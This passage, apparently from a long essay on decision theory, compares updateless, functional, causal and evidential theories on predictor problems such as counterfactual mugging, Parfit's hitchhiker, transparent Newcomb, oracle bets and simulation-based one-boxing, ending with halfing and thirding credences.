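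An agent can also be partly updateless. If it gave gains on heads 98% of the weight of losses on tails, it would pay $100 when the prize on heads was $10,000, as in Nesov's example, but would refuse if the prize were only $101. A fully updateless agent would pay in both cases.

Another commenter on Fallenstein's post observed that if somebody copies a UDT agent, both copies will care about the first copy to the same extent, whereas each copy of a typical selfish human will care more about itself. The commenter thought that this kind of selfishness lay behind the intuition against paying, and that until we know whether the selfishness is a mistake, it is hard to argue that UDT must be right about counterfactual mugging.

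### When updating gives the same answer

Choosing a policy in advance usually leads to the same actions as updating. This follows from two conditions. What the agent observes in each world doesn't depend on its policy, and the outcome in each world depends only on how the agent responds to what it observes there.

Write x(w) for what the agent observes in world w, and U(w, a) for the utility of responding with act a there. Under the two conditions, the value of a policy is

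V(f) = Σ_w P(w) × U(w, f(x(w))).

The agent can group the worlds by what it observes in them:

V(f) = Σ_x [ Σ_w P(w) × U(w, f(x)) ],

where each inner sum includes only the worlds in which the agent observes x. The response f(x) appears in the bracket for x and in no other, so the agent can choose the best response to each observation separately. Now divide the bracket by P(x), the total prior probability of the worlds in it. Each P(w) becomes P(w)/P(x), which is the probability that an updating agent would give to w after observing x. Dividing by a fixed positive number doesn't change which response comes out best, so the updateless agent and the updating agent choose the same one.

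Engineers rely on this result too. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, derives it for an agent that maximises average utility in a known environment, and concludes that such an agent needs to keep only the updated probabilities from an observation.

Dai's 2009 post illustrates the agreement with an urn that holds five red and five white balls. A program draws them one by one, and before each draw S states a probability that the next ball is red. S earns a logarithmic score, which is highest on average when the stated probability matches the true frequency. The balls can come out in 3,628,800 orders, and S gives them equal weight. In 806,400 of them the first two balls are red, and in 302,400 of those the third is red as well. The best response to the history "red, red" is therefore 302,400/806,400, or 3/8. An agent that updated would get the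 same number by noticing that three of the eight remaining balls are red. Making several predictions in each world doesn't change the result, because the scores add up and no prediction affects which ball comes next.

In the predictor problems, at least one of the conditions fails. With transparent boxes, the agent's policy affects whether it sees a full box, so the first condition fails. In counterfactual mugging, Omega asks for money on tails whatever the agent's policy is, so the first condition holds. The second fails because the outcome on heads depends on how the agent would respond to a request it receives only on tails. In the copying game, the outcome depends on the responses to both numbers together. UDT 1.0 had trouble there, even though it doesn't update, because it still tried to solve the problem one input at a time.

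The second condition can fail even if every observation is real. *SUDT* includes a problem, originally from a forum user called Psy-Kosh, in which Omega puts a million people in separate rooms and tosses a coin that has a 1/1,000 chance of landing heads. If it lands heads, Omega asks everyone to choose H or T. If it lands tails, Omega asks only one person, picked at random. Omega destroys the world unless the coin lands heads and everyone says H, or it lands tails and the chosen person says T. All the participants want humanity to survive, and they all reason the same way.

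If everyone would answer T when asked, humanity survives with probability 0.999, whereas if everyone would answer H, it survives only when the coin lands heads, with probability 0.001. Yet if Omega asks you and you update on being asked, H seems to be the right answer. Omega was certain to ask you on heads but had only a one-in-a-million chance of asking you on tails, so your updated odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of heads. Updating rules out the worlds where Omega asked somebody else, but in those worlds the other person answers as you would, so your policy still affects what happens.

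Economists call the two principles that conflict in these problems dynamic consistency and consequentialism. Dynamic consistency requires an agent to keep preferring the plan it preferred before it learned anything. Consequentialism, in the sense used here, requires it to ignore events that its observations have ruled out. Galanis (2019), in *Dynamic Consistency, Valuable Information and Subjective Beliefs*, notes that both are compatible with ordinary expected utility and Bayesian updating. But in counterfactual mugging, an agent whose preferred plan before the toss was to pay can't satisfy both. A UDT agent gives up consequentialism and pays. CDT and EDT agents refuse and so give up dynamic consistency, as the forum's reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* observes.

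### Is an observation only an index?

UDT 1.1 chooses a policy first, then uses the agent's input only to look up a response in that policy. This could suggest that an observation is just a row number in a table. Chris Leong's *A Short Note on UDT* emphasises that a policy maps inputs to outputs, not situations to outputs. Any program does something when it receives an input, even if it only crashes, so a predictor can forecast an agent's response even to an impossible input.

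Vladimir Nesov replied that treating observations as a mere index throws out useful understanding. An input may misrepresent the situation in which the agent receives it. But the agent's response matters for the inputs it can't rule out as possible, so these inputs belong to situations that might be real. If an agent can treat anything it observes as a description of a world, it can probably treat all these inputs that way. Nesov also thought the index view might make it hard to discuss the moral worth of the situations behind the inputs.

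Nesov takes UDT 1.1 to show that a model of the world based only on what the agent sees now is incomplete, because it leaves out versions of the agent that see something else. The agent can't coordinate with versions its model omits, so it should be "somewhat agnostic" about what it sees, though it needn't ignore it.

Leong denied having reduced observations to arbitrary labels, arguing that the input "full box" can stand for a full box because any agent that could really be in front of one would interpret it that way.

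The formula partly supports the index view, because the words used to label inputs don't affect the agent's choices. If somebody swaps "full" and "empty" in everything the agent receives, and changes its model of the world to match, it will make the same choices and earn the same money. But to build that model, the agent must understand where each input comes from, such as a real box or a predictor's simulation. If it knew its inputs only as row numbers, it could look up responses in a finished table but couldn't have worked out what the table should contain.

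An agent with limited computing power also needs to use its input to decide which parts of the policy to work out. With a hundred possible inputs and two responses to each, there are about 10³⁰ policies. Dai described a program that searches every option only to keep the description simple, and expected a practical version to use a cleverer method.

Nesov's point about possibility also applies to inputs that nobody ends up receiving. Before an agent has chosen a policy, it can't rule out a demand from the researcher with the computer virus, so it has to consider the demand even if the policy it then chooses prevents that demand.

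### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares's FDT treats observations much as UDT 1.0 does. An FDT agent has beliefs and a graph of how things depend on one another, including on the results of computations. When it receives input x, it considers each act, supposes that its decision procedure returns that act on x, and follows the effects through the graph. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that if the input is y instead, a CDT agent conditions its beliefs on y, while an FDT agent keeps its beliefs unchanged and makes its supposition about a different variable, the output of its procedure on y.

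The formula in their paper chooses one act at a time, although they say they prefer a version that chooses whole policies. The difference doesn't affect any of the problems they discuss, but it matters in some problems with several agents, such as Dai's copying game.

FDT chooses a policy without updating, and it counts logical consequences as well as physical ones. A theory can do either without the other, so MacDermott and colleagues compare theories on two problems, the transparent boxes and a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. The updateless version of CDT leaves the $1,000 behind but defects against its copy, because it doesn't count the copy's choice as an effect of its own choice. A version of FDT that updates cooperates with its copy but takes both boxes. Standard FDT leaves the $1,000 and cooperates. An updateless version of EDT does the same without needing an account of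 logical consequences, and MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT.

Soares and Fallenstein find the same two ideas in UDT. They add that a causal theory that only chooses policies would still pay the researcher who had copied the agent's original code. None of this makes a difference in simpler problems. Yudkowsky and Soares show that CDT, EDT and FDT agree whenever the agent's act is correlated only with its own effects and the decision procedure that produced it.

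The exact difference between FDT and UDT is unclear because neither has a complete formal definition. MacDermott and colleagues read Dai as intending UDT to be an evidential theory, in which the agent treats its output as evidence, but they think its notion of dependence is close enough to FDT's to classify the two together. Yudkowsky and Soares also assume that the agent already has a correct graph of logical dependencies, much as Dai assumes a mathematical intuition. They say that working out how to learn such a graph from observation and experiment may be their theory's largest open problem.

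## What does it mean to respond to an impossible situation?

An updateless agent's policy also covers impossible inputs. It is hard to say what a predictor is forecasting for these inputs, because no situation could prove the forecast right or wrong.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

The standard example comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man's car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other driver and asks her to take him home. He can't pay her until they get there, so he promises her a large reward. He can't lie convincingly because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He also never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he knows he wouldn't pay. The driver can tell, so she leaves him in the desert for the night.

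Parfit considers the reply that the man could decide to keep his promise, since that decision would get him home. He answers that nobody can decide to do what they know they will not do. The man would be better off if he were trustworthy, but Parfit does not conclude that paying would be rational by the standard of self-interest. He compares the case to one in which a man takes a drug that makes him crazy, so that an armed robber can't threaten him into opening a safe. It is rational to take the drug and to stay drugged while the robber is in the house, yet what the man does under its influence is irrational. On this view, as on MacAskill's, a person can have good reason to become someone who pays and still act irrationally when he pays.

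Parfit's driver only reads the traveller's face. In forum discussions she is usually a predictor, who takes the traveller to town only if she forecasts that he would pay once there. In Chris Leong's post *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, a traveller who would pay loses 50 units of utility by paying, and one who would refuse loses 1,000,000 by being left in the desert.

The difficulty appears when the driver predicts perfectly. Suppose the traveller never pays. Asking what he would do in town assumes that the driver took him there, and she takes only people who pay, so he both pays and doesn't pay. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. If he pays, then either he pays or the moon is made of cheese. But he doesn't pay, so the moon is made of cheese. A driver who reasoned this way could prove both that the traveller would pay and that he would refuse. The forum's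 reference entry *Perfect Predictor* uses the hitchhiker to show that it can be unclear what such a predictor is predicting.

Leong considers having the driver ask whether it is logically coherent for this traveller to be in town. If it is, the traveller will pay. But it is hard to say what feature of a traveller would make his presence in town incoherent. A commitment to refuse to pay in a situation that can't occur seems to be no commitment. Committing to make the situation impossible doesn't help either, since anyone who is in a situation would seem to know that it is possible.

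### Asking about an input

Leong proposes that the driver ask how the traveller responds to an input that represents the town. The post builds this question in four steps.

1. Describe each possible world with a hole in it. The description includes the rules of the problem and facts such as the time and place, but leaves out how the traveller makes decisions.
2. Give each of these world models at least one sequence of observations. The rules of the problem count as observations too, as if an oracle had told them to the traveller.
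3. Specify a fixed procedure that takes a sequence of observations and returns a number, which is the label of a world model.
4. Specify the traveller's decision rule, which takes a label and returns an action.

The hitchhiker problem has three world models.

| Label | World model | Observations, besides the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The traveller meets the driver in the desert | Desert |
| 2 | The driver forecast payment, and the traveller is in town | Desert, then town |
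| 3 | The driver forecast refusal, and the traveller is still in the desert | Desert, then desert |

The decision rule takes a label as its input because a label, such as the number 2, is never contradictory, while the world model may be once it includes the traveller. Let o be a sequence of observations, f the procedure that labels it, and d the traveller's decision rule. The driver's forecast is then d(f(o)), which is defined even if no traveller with rule d could ever observe o.

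If a traveller always pays, his decision rule returns "pay" on label 2. The driver takes him to town, where his observations lead to label 2, so he pays and loses 50. His decision rule fits into the hole in the second world model because the forecast in that model matches what he does.

A traveller who never pays has a rule that returns "refuse" on label 2, so the driver leaves him behind. He observes the desert twice, which leads to label 3, and he loses 1,000,000. Putting his rule into the second world model would cause a contradiction, since he would refuse after a perfect driver had forecast that he would pay. But the driver only needs to know what his rule returns on label 2, so she doesn't have to put him in that model.

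If this traveller somehow received label 2, he could infer from his own model that he can't be in town. He would still do something, and his model could be wrong. So his commitment to refuse in town has a definite meaning, which is that he will refuse if he observes a certain sequence.

Leong calls a situation "conditionally consistent" if some agents could be in it and others could not. In the terms of *A Short Note on UDT*, being in town is compatible with a traveller who pays but not with one who doesn't. A town that both does and doesn't have a bank is not conditionally consistent, because nobody could be there. Compatibility can also depend on something other than an agent's responses. If the driver took only travellers who ran particular source code, a traveller with different code might stay in the desert even though he would pay. Leong says UDT isn't designed for such problems.

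The forecast also depends on how finely one describes the observations. Suppose a traveller would pay if the driver dropped him at a bank but refuse if she dropped him at a station. Both sequences of observations lead to "in town", so there is no single forecast until somebody specifies where he arrives. Leong hopes to extend the method to questions such as "What if the 1000th digit of pi were even?" An agent can receive an input that says the digit is even. Leong accepts that this makes the question consistent but gives little help in working out what would follow.

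### Changing the predictor or the logic

Letting the driver make mistakes also avoids the contradiction. Leong imagines that she draws a random number from 1 to 10,000. If it is 1, she takes the traveller to town whatever he would do there. Otherwise, she predicts his choice perfectly. Suppose she draws 120 and leaves a non-payer in the desert. We can easily imagine her drawing 1 instead, in which case he would have reached town and refused to pay.

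The advice hardly changes, because paying costs 50, whereas refusing costs 0.9999 × 1,000,000, or 999,900, on average. But Leong objects that agents may want to treat perfect and fallible predictors differently. If a traveller pays perfect drivers and cheats fallible ones, a perfect driver who forecasts his behaviour by pretending to be fallible would wrongly expect him to cheat and would leave him in the desert. If he does the reverse, she would wrongly expect him to pay and would drive him to town for nothing.

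A traveller might not be able to tell whether the driver he has met is a perfect predictor or one who occasionally errs. A driver who errs once in 10,000 forecasts still has about an even chance of getting her first 6,900 right. If the traveller uses the same rule for both kinds of driver, imagining that a perfect predictor has a small chance of error gives the right forecast. This method fails only as a general account of what a perfect predictor predicts.

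Another option is to keep the perfect driver and use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything. The driver could then suppose that a non-payer is in town without being able to prove that the moon is made of cheese. In many such logics, though, she could still derive both that he pays and that he doesn't, so she would need a further rule to choose a forecast. Leong also doubts that every agent can represent contradictory situations, and suspects there would be several ways to do it, with no obvious reason to prefer one. He therefore prefers to work with inputs directly.

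### Inside an impossible situation

Vladimir Nesov, in a comment on Leong's first post, disputed the idea that being in a situation lets you conclude that the situation is possible. We can reason about what an agent would think in an impossible situation. If nothing the agent observes reveals that the situation is impossible, the agent can't tell. An agent that always concludes "this is possible" will then be wrong in every impossible situation that somebody considers.

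Those mistakes can affect what really happens. A traveller in town might reason that the driver must have brought him, so he is safe from the desert whatever he does and may as well keep his money. The driver can follow this reasoning while they are both still in the desert, and she will leave him there because of it. If he accepted that the town he sees might be part of an impossible situation the driver is considering, he would have a reason to pay.

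Part of the disagreement was about words. Leong had called it meaningless to ask what an agent does in an impossible situation, but meaningful to ask how it responds to an impossible input. Nesov thought anyone who answers the second question has found a way to reason about the situation, so calling the first one meaningless is misleading. Leong replied that all contradictory situations are logically equivalent, so an agent that responded to the situations themselves would have to do the same thing in all of them, even across unrelated problems, whereas an agent can respond differently to different descriptions.

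Nesov and Leong returned to the subject in the comments on *A Short Note on UDT*. Nesov said that people usually treat the desert and the town as separate scenes, so they can imagine a traveller in town who remembers that the driver expected him to refuse to pay and didn't take him there. This is impossible, but Nesov thought such situations must count as "real enough" for us to find the agent in them. He found Leong's inputs easier to describe but harder to reason with in unexpected examples. He also agreed that something was wrong with the hitchhiker problem as Leong understood it, and that UDT couldn't handle that version either.

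### Making bad outcomes inconsistent

Nate Soares goes further in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange with an anonymous correspondent that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute edited and published. He describes decisions as a way to control which situations are impossible. A deterministic program may compare several actions, but it will return only one. Returning any other would contradict a full description of the program and its surroundings. Soares thinks programmers have such a program compare actions so that returning a bad one would contradict the way it works.

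Soares's first example is a choice between $1 and $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will hit the agent's brain and make it do the opposite of what it otherwise would, in which case it will need a $1,000 hospital visit. The agent is told that it takes the $100 if and only if a ray has hit it. An EDT agent concludes that taking the $100 would mean a net loss of $900, so it takes the $1, which makes the statement true. A CDT or FDT agent takes the $100 anyway. Nobody can truthfully make that statement to such an agent, and Soares counts this in favour of the agent's decision theory.

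His main example is a blackmail letter. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts whether she would pay $1,000 if she received a certain letter. The predictor sends the letter only if she has no termites and would pay, or if she has termites and would refuse. The letter explains all this and asks for the money.

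| Policy | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on receiving the letter | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| Refuse on receiving the letter | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

Her policy determines when she gets the letter but doesn't affect the termites. If the chance of termites is 10%, a policy of paying costs $100,900 on average and a policy of refusing costs $100,000. An EDT agent that updates on the letter will pay, because paying would then be evidence that the house is sound. CDT and FDT agents refuse.

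Soares's correspondent was puzzled because paying seems to be the best response to the letter, even though refusing was the best policy beforehand. Once the letter has arrived, a homeowner who pays must have no termites, since anything else would contradict the forecast. Soares answers that paying can't remove termites, so whoever pays just loses $1,000. He advises the homeowner to act as if she doesn't yet know whether she is in a contradictory world. In his words, "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked". To decide whether to send a letter to a house without termites, the predictor has to imagine her receiving one there. If she would refuse to pay, that situation is impossible and the predictor doesn't send the letter.

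A homeowner whose policy is to refuse can receive the letter if she has termites. If she has no termites, she can never receive it, but the predictor still considers how she would respond to it. She can't see the termites, so her input is the same in the possible situation and the impossible one. Nesov's warning therefore applies even to an input that an agent might really get. According to Soares, the example still works if the predictor is right only 99% of the time. A homeowner who would refuse and has no termites could then receive the letter, though this is unlikely, and paying would still do nothing about termites.

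The correspondent also suspected that many problems with perfect predictors contradict themselves, which would make CDT's recommendations in them irrelevant. One such problem is Death in Damascus. Death, who can perfectly predict where a woman will be, tells her in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or make a costly journey to Aleppo. If she follows CDT and expects to stay, she believes that Death will be in Damascus, so she prefers Aleppo. Once she expects to go to Aleppo, she prefers Damascus. Soares says that a program that followed the CDT formula exactly would crash or loop unless it were given a procedure for settling its beliefs.

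In the MIRI exchange, Soares objects that CDT makes the woman consider the wrong impossibilities, including ones in which she escapes. He doesn't object to considering impossibilities as such, since any deterministic agent that compares actions must consider some that it will not take. An FDT agent supposes that Death would be wherever she went, so she stays in Damascus and saves the cost of the journey.

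Leong found it strange to talk of making an outcome inconsistent when, in a deterministic world, it was inconsistent all along. He preferred to say that someone can write a program that nobody could put in a certain situation, because of how the program would respond to input representing that situation. This describes the refusing homeowner equally well, without suggesting that her decision makes a possible world impossible.

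### When a predictor announces its forecast

A CDT agent that takes the $100 falsifies one particular claim about its own behaviour. It is easy to design a machine that falsifies any prediction it is shown of its next action. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael calls such a machine a "counterpredictive device" and asks what would happen if it met the intelligence that Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined, which knows the position and momentum of every particle in a deterministic universe and can therefore predict everything that will happen.

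Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, describe a predictor that must print a forecast P, either 0 or 1, of an action A that a device will take later. The forecast is accurate if P = A. The device sees the forecast and does the opposite, so A = 1 − P. An accurate forecast would then have to satisfy P = 1 − P, and neither 0 nor 1 does.

The device doesn't need free will, since a simple program can turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. More knowledge wouldn't help the predictor either. If the predictor prints 0 whenever it can't find a solution, everybody, including the predictor, can work out that the device will do 1. But if the predictor printed 1 instead, the device would do 0. According to Rummens and Cuypers, this happens because a printed forecast is itself an event in the world and helps cause the action. An observer outside the universe could still predict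 everything in it, because the device would never receive those forecasts.

Let r(y) be what an agent does after hearing the forecast y. An announced forecast can be accurate only if r(y) = y. If a traveller pays no matter what the driver tells him, she can accurately announce that he will pay. If he always does the opposite of what he hears, she can't announce an accurate forecast, although she can still make one and keep it to herself. "A perfect driver told me that I will pay" is thus a conditionally consistent situation, compatible with the first kind of traveller but not the second.

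### Who sees the full box?

In the usual statement of the transparent Newcomb problem, you see $1,000,000 in the box. In *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*, Leong argues that if we take this literally and the predictor is perfect, you have no choice to make, because only somebody who will leave the $1,000 can really see the million. To compare one-boxing with two-boxing, we have to relax some part of the description.

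Leong had previously suggested erasing the information that the box is full. In this post he prefers to read "you see a full box" as "you see a full box, or a simulation of you does". A two-boxer can then face the problem without contradiction. The simulation sees the full box and takes both boxes, and the real person finds the box empty. We can compare this outcome with the one-boxer's million to say which choice is better. Leong thinks people treat the relaxed version as the same problem by social convention, not because of a mathematical result.

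One commenter thought there was nothing to explain, and wrote a short program in which a two-boxer takes part in the transparent Newcomb's problem without contradiction. Leong didn't dispute the code, but said that somebody still had to justify it as a translation of the problem's wording. The commenter accepted this and agreed that they didn't really disagree.

Another commenter doubted that the difference between "you" and "a simulation of you" matters. One could replace a person's neurons with tiny machines, move the whole system into software, and gradually simplify it until one was proving theorems about it instead of running it, with no obvious point at which it stopped being the person. Leong replied that someone who sells a signed Michael Jackson CD has lied to the buyer if he forged the signature, even if it matches a real one atom for atom. Leong accepted that some simulations might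 be you in some sense, but objected to assuming that all of them are. A simulation that predicts your choice has to make the same choice but could differ in every other way.

The simulation wording is also too narrow for a predictor that works on paper, since only a real one-boxer then sees a full box. Leong's account of inputs covers this case because it depends only on what the agent's procedure returns on the input "full box". But under either reading, the agent can no longer assume that there is $1,000,000 in front of it. People who favour taking both boxes may reply that this changes the fact their argument depends on. They can restore that fact by making the predictor slightly fallible, so that a two-boxer occasionally does see the money.

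### Does an oracle's statement hold in worlds that never occur?

Joe Carlsmith describes a betting problem in which the Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees gains 1 if they win and loses 2 if they don't. A bet on the Red Sox gains 2 if they win and loses 1 if they don't. Always betting on the Yankees earns 0.7 per bet on average, and always betting on the Red Sox loses 0.7.

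Before you bet, an infallible Oracle tells you whether you will win. If you will win, you would rather win 2 on the Red Sox than 1 on the Yankees, and if you will lose, you would rather lose 1 on the Red Sox than 2 on the Yankees. An EDT agent is therefore supposed to bet on the Red Sox whatever the Oracle says, and so lose 90% of the time.

In *Oracle predictions don't apply to non-existent worlds*, Leong argues that this reasoning wrongly treats the Oracle's statement as true whichever bet you make. Suppose the Yankees are going to win, and you would bet on them if the Oracle said you would win your bet. The Oracle can then truthfully say so. If you would bet on the Red Sox after hearing this, the Oracle would not say it. The table shows which statements the Oracle could truthfully make to people with different policies.

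| Policy | Yankees will win | Red Sox will win |
|---|---|---|
| Always bet on the Yankees | "You will win" | "You will lose" |
| Always bet on the Red Sox | "You will lose" | "You will win" |
| Yankees on "win", Red Sox on "lose" | Either | Neither |
| Red Sox on "win", Yankees on "lose" | Neither | Either |

Under either of the last two policies, the Oracle has to stay silent in some games. To calculate the agent's earnings under these policies, we would also need to know which statement the Oracle makes when both would be true, and how the agent bets when it hears nothing.

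Several commenters on Leong's post wanted to keep the simpler idea that an oracle only says true things. One argued that if you hear "you will win", bet on the Red Sox and lose, then whatever spoke to you wasn't an oracle. Another imagined an oracle saying that a taxi will arrive in one minute. You can safely get your coat, because the taxi will arrive whether or not you do. Leong's warning is needed only when a statement's truth depends on how the listener responds to it.

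Nesov suggested that an agent should suppose the Oracle is right in each world it considers, even though the Oracle only has to be right about the decision the agent really makes. The agent already supposes that it makes various decisions, although its program allows only one. This seems natural for an infallible speaker, but in the betting problem it brings back the argument for the Red Sox, since winning 2 is better than winning 1 and losing 1 is better than losing 2. An agent that compares policies before hearing the Oracle can see that always betting on the Yankees earns more than always betting on the Red Sox.

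Leong thinks the betting problem also weakens the case for two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, because that case relies on the predictor's forecast staying the same whichever choice the agent considers. He admits that the betting problem might show only that announced forecasts can vary. In the standard Newcomb problem, nobody announces the forecast. A causal decision theorist holds the forecast fixed because the agent can't affect the past, and doesn't need to assume that the predictor would be right about every choice.

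Nesov also proposed a version in which the Oracle charges an unavoidable fee of 100 after making its prediction. An agent should then try to make it impossible for the Oracle to predict correctly. If the agent always bets on the Yankees, it pays the fee every time and loses 99.3 on average. If it instead bets on the Red Sox on hearing "win", and on the Yankees on hearing "lose" or nothing, either prediction would be false whenever the Yankees are going to win. The Oracle has to stay silent in those cases, so the agent pays the fee only 10% of the time and loses about 9 on average. To rule out saying "win" when the Yankees are going to win, the Oracle has to work out how the agent would respond to a statement that the Oracle will never make in that situation.

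## Should an agent believe that it may be the predictor's simulation?

An updateless agent doesn't need to decide whether its input is real. An agent that updates has to assign a probability to being the copy that the predictor runs to make its forecast. If that probability isn't negligible, the agent may be able to follow causal decision theory and still take one box in Newcomb's problem.

### A causal reason to take one box

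Aaronson made this argument in 2005. Neal published a version in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), having first written it up about twenty years earlier in a paper that the journal *Mind* rejected. Both start from the view that an accurate predictor must run a copy of the chooser. Aaronson imagines somebody pinching himself to prove that he is the original, but the copy would do the same and be just as convinced.

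If the chooser is the copy, the predictor hasn't filled the opaque box yet. Taking one box will cause it to put $1,000,000 there for the original. If the chooser is the original, the money is already in place or it isn't, and leaving the other box behind costs $1,000. Let q be the chooser's credence, or degree of belief, that it is the copy. The advantage of taking one box is then

q × $1,000,000 − (1 − q) × $1,000.

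Cooper and colleagues calculate this for a credence of one half, which gives $499,500. But the expression is positive whenever 1,001,000 × q is more than 1,000, so any credence above 1/1001, or about 0.1%, favours taking one box.

Causes still come before their effects when the predictor runs a simulation. The forum post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* describes a predictor that scans the original, runs the copy, reads the copy's choice and fills the box before the original chooses. One commenter objected that a theory which lets a choice affect an earlier forecast isn't causal decision theory. Neal answered that the copy's choice comes before the forecast, and that people are often unsure where they are in a series of events. For example, someone may know from family stories that she is descended from a famous person without knowing whether she is a grandchild or a great-grandchild.

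Nozick argued for taking both boxes by imagining a friend who can see into them and would tell you to take both, whatever he saw. Neal replies that the friend may not be there, since the predictor might be simulating you without him. If the friend is there and understands the situation, Neal thinks he will recommend taking one box, presumably because he can't rule out being part of the simulation too.

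The forum post applies the same reasoning to counterfactual mugging, assuming that the predictor simulates the agent only if the coin lands heads. An agent that hears the request for $100 is then the simulated copy if the coin landed heads, or the original if it landed tails. With Nesov's stakes and a credence of one half in each, paying has an expected value of $4,950, the same as the policy of paying had before the toss. The agent can update on the request and still count the $10,000, because hearing the request no longer rules out heads.

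### A copy that runs, can't tell and cares

The argument works only if the predictor runs a copy of the chooser. A commenter on Aaronson's post suggested that if the argument became famous, the predictor could forecast one-boxing for anyone who knew and accepted it, without simulating them. A chooser who realised this could take both boxes. Another commenter thought that the predictor's perfect record was better evidence of trickery than of simulation, since a good stage magician could change the contents of the box after the choice. Such trickery would also be a reason to take one box, but it wouldn't depend on the chooser being a simulation.

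The low threshold makes the argument fairly robust against doubts like these. If an agent thinks there is only a 1% chance that the predictor runs a copy of it, and divides that 1% evenly between being the copy and being the original, its credence in being the copy is 0.5%, about five times what it needs. But if the agent is certain that the predictor merely proved a theorem about its source code, q is zero and CDT recommends taking both boxes again. An updateless agent would still take one box, because the theorem is about what its own procedure returns. To get the same result, a causal reasoner would have to accept Cooper and colleagues' suggestion that an agent should identify with a forecast even if nobody ran a simulation to make it.

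The predictor can also make mistakes, as long as they have nothing to do with how anyone chooses. Neal imagines an accurate simulation followed by a careless assistant who sometimes fills the wrong box, and whose errors a participant therefore can't exploit. But if the simulation itself went wrong whenever a participant thought of a certain argument, a participant who noticed herself thinking of it would have reason to believe that the forecast wasn't about her.

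The copy must also be unable to tell whether it is a copy. A predictor has a reason to ensure this, because a copy that knows it is a copy may choose differently from the original. But other instances of an agent may be easier to tell apart. Cooper and colleagues mention a prisoner's dilemma between twins who reason alike but wear shoes of different colours, so each can look down and see which twin she is. If she gives credence only to being someone who sees what she sees, she should defect according to CDT, even though her choice is still good evidence about her sister's. Cooper and colleagues therefore let an agent give credence to being something that acts as it does but has different observations.

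Finally, the argument requires the copy to want the original to be rich. Neal supposes that the copy sympathises with the original, or that both had always planned to give the money to charity. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* admits that the argument may fail here, but adds that a designer would probably want to build such a preference into an agent. A copy that cares only about its own future gains nothing from either choice. A selfish agent that might be the copy should therefore ignore that possibility and take both boxes, in case it is the original.

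A little sympathy for the original reverses this. If the copy values a dollar for the original at w times a dollar for itself, and q is one half, one-boxing is better whenever w is above 0.001.

### One choice or two?

An updateless agent reaches the same answer by a different calculation. The same output determines both the forecast and the agent's act, so an agent facing a perfect predictor compares $1,000,000 with $1,000.

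A causal reasoner never makes this comparison. As Cooper and colleagues point out, it can influence either the prediction or the physical choice, but not both. It treats the other instance as a separate person whose choice is already fixed or will be made without it. It therefore averages a gain of $1,000,000 if it influences the prediction and a loss of $1,000 if it influences the physical choice, which gives $499,500, half of $999,000.

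The halving doesn't matter as long as the agent assigns the right probability, q, to being the simulation. Suppose the sure box holds a dollars and the predicted box may hold b. Judged in advance, one-boxing is better with a perfect predictor whenever b is greater than a. A causal reasoner with q = 1/2 uses the same test, because q × b exceeds (1 − q) × a exactly when b exceeds a. With q = 1/10, it would one-box only if b were more than nine times a. With Nozick's amounts, it one-boxes at either value of q, because b is a thousand times a. To match the policy that is best in advance in general, the agent needs a rule for setting q.

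### Halfing and thirding

If a perfect predictor always runs one copy of the agent, there are two instances of the agent, and it is natural for the agent to give a credence of one half to being the simulation. The right credence is less clear when the predictor only sometimes runs a copy. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with their 75% accurate predictor, which could work by tossing a coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor fills the opaque box at random. If it lands tails, the predictor simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. A one-boxer therefore finds the million with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75.

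There are two common rules for dividing credence in such cases. With halfing, an agent that was certain to have its present experience whichever way the coin landed keeps its original credence in heads and tails, then divides the credence for each result evenly among the instances of itself that would exist given that result. With thirding, an agent gives each possible situation a credence proportional to the expected number of instances of itself there.

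| Where the agent is | Halfing | Thirding |
|---|---|---|
| Original, after heads | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Original, after tails | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Simulation, after tails | 1/4 | 1/3 |

The names come from the Sleeping Beauty problem, which has the same structure. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday. If the coin landed tails, they give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this, but when she wakes she can't tell what day it is. How likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

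David Lewis argued that Beauty should give heads a probability of 1/2, because she knew all along that she would wake up and has learned nothing new. Adam Elga argued for 1/3, because over many runs of the experiment, a third of the awakenings would follow heads. Neal finds the case for 1/3 conclusive. One of his arguments uses a bet, offered at every awakening, that wins Beauty $2 on tails and loses her $3 on heads. If she accepts it every time, she wins $4 on tails and loses $3 on heads, for an average gain of 50 cents per run. If she gave heads a probability of 1/2 and considered each bet by itself, she would expect to lose 50 cents and would refuse. With a probability of 1/3, she would expect to gain 33 cents and would accept.

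In Newcomb's problem with the usual sums and a predictor that is 75% accurate, a causal reasoner should take one box under either rule. The advantage is $249,250 with halfing and about $332,667 with thirding. But the two rules disagree if the most the opaque box can hold is $2,500. One-boxing is still the better policy in that case, worth $1,875 on average compared with $1,625 for taking both. A causal reasoner who uses thirding calculates an advantage of about $167 for one-boxing. One who uses halfing calculates an advantage of $125 for taking both, because the agent assigns only a 1/4 chance to being the copy that can bring about the $2,500, and a 3/4 chance to being the original, who would lose $1,000 by taking one box.

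Thirding gets this right because it counts every instance. The simulation exists half the time and the original always exists, so there are 1.5 instances on average. Multiplying the thirder's advantage of $167 by 1.5 gives $250, the difference between the two policies.

### The absent-minded driver

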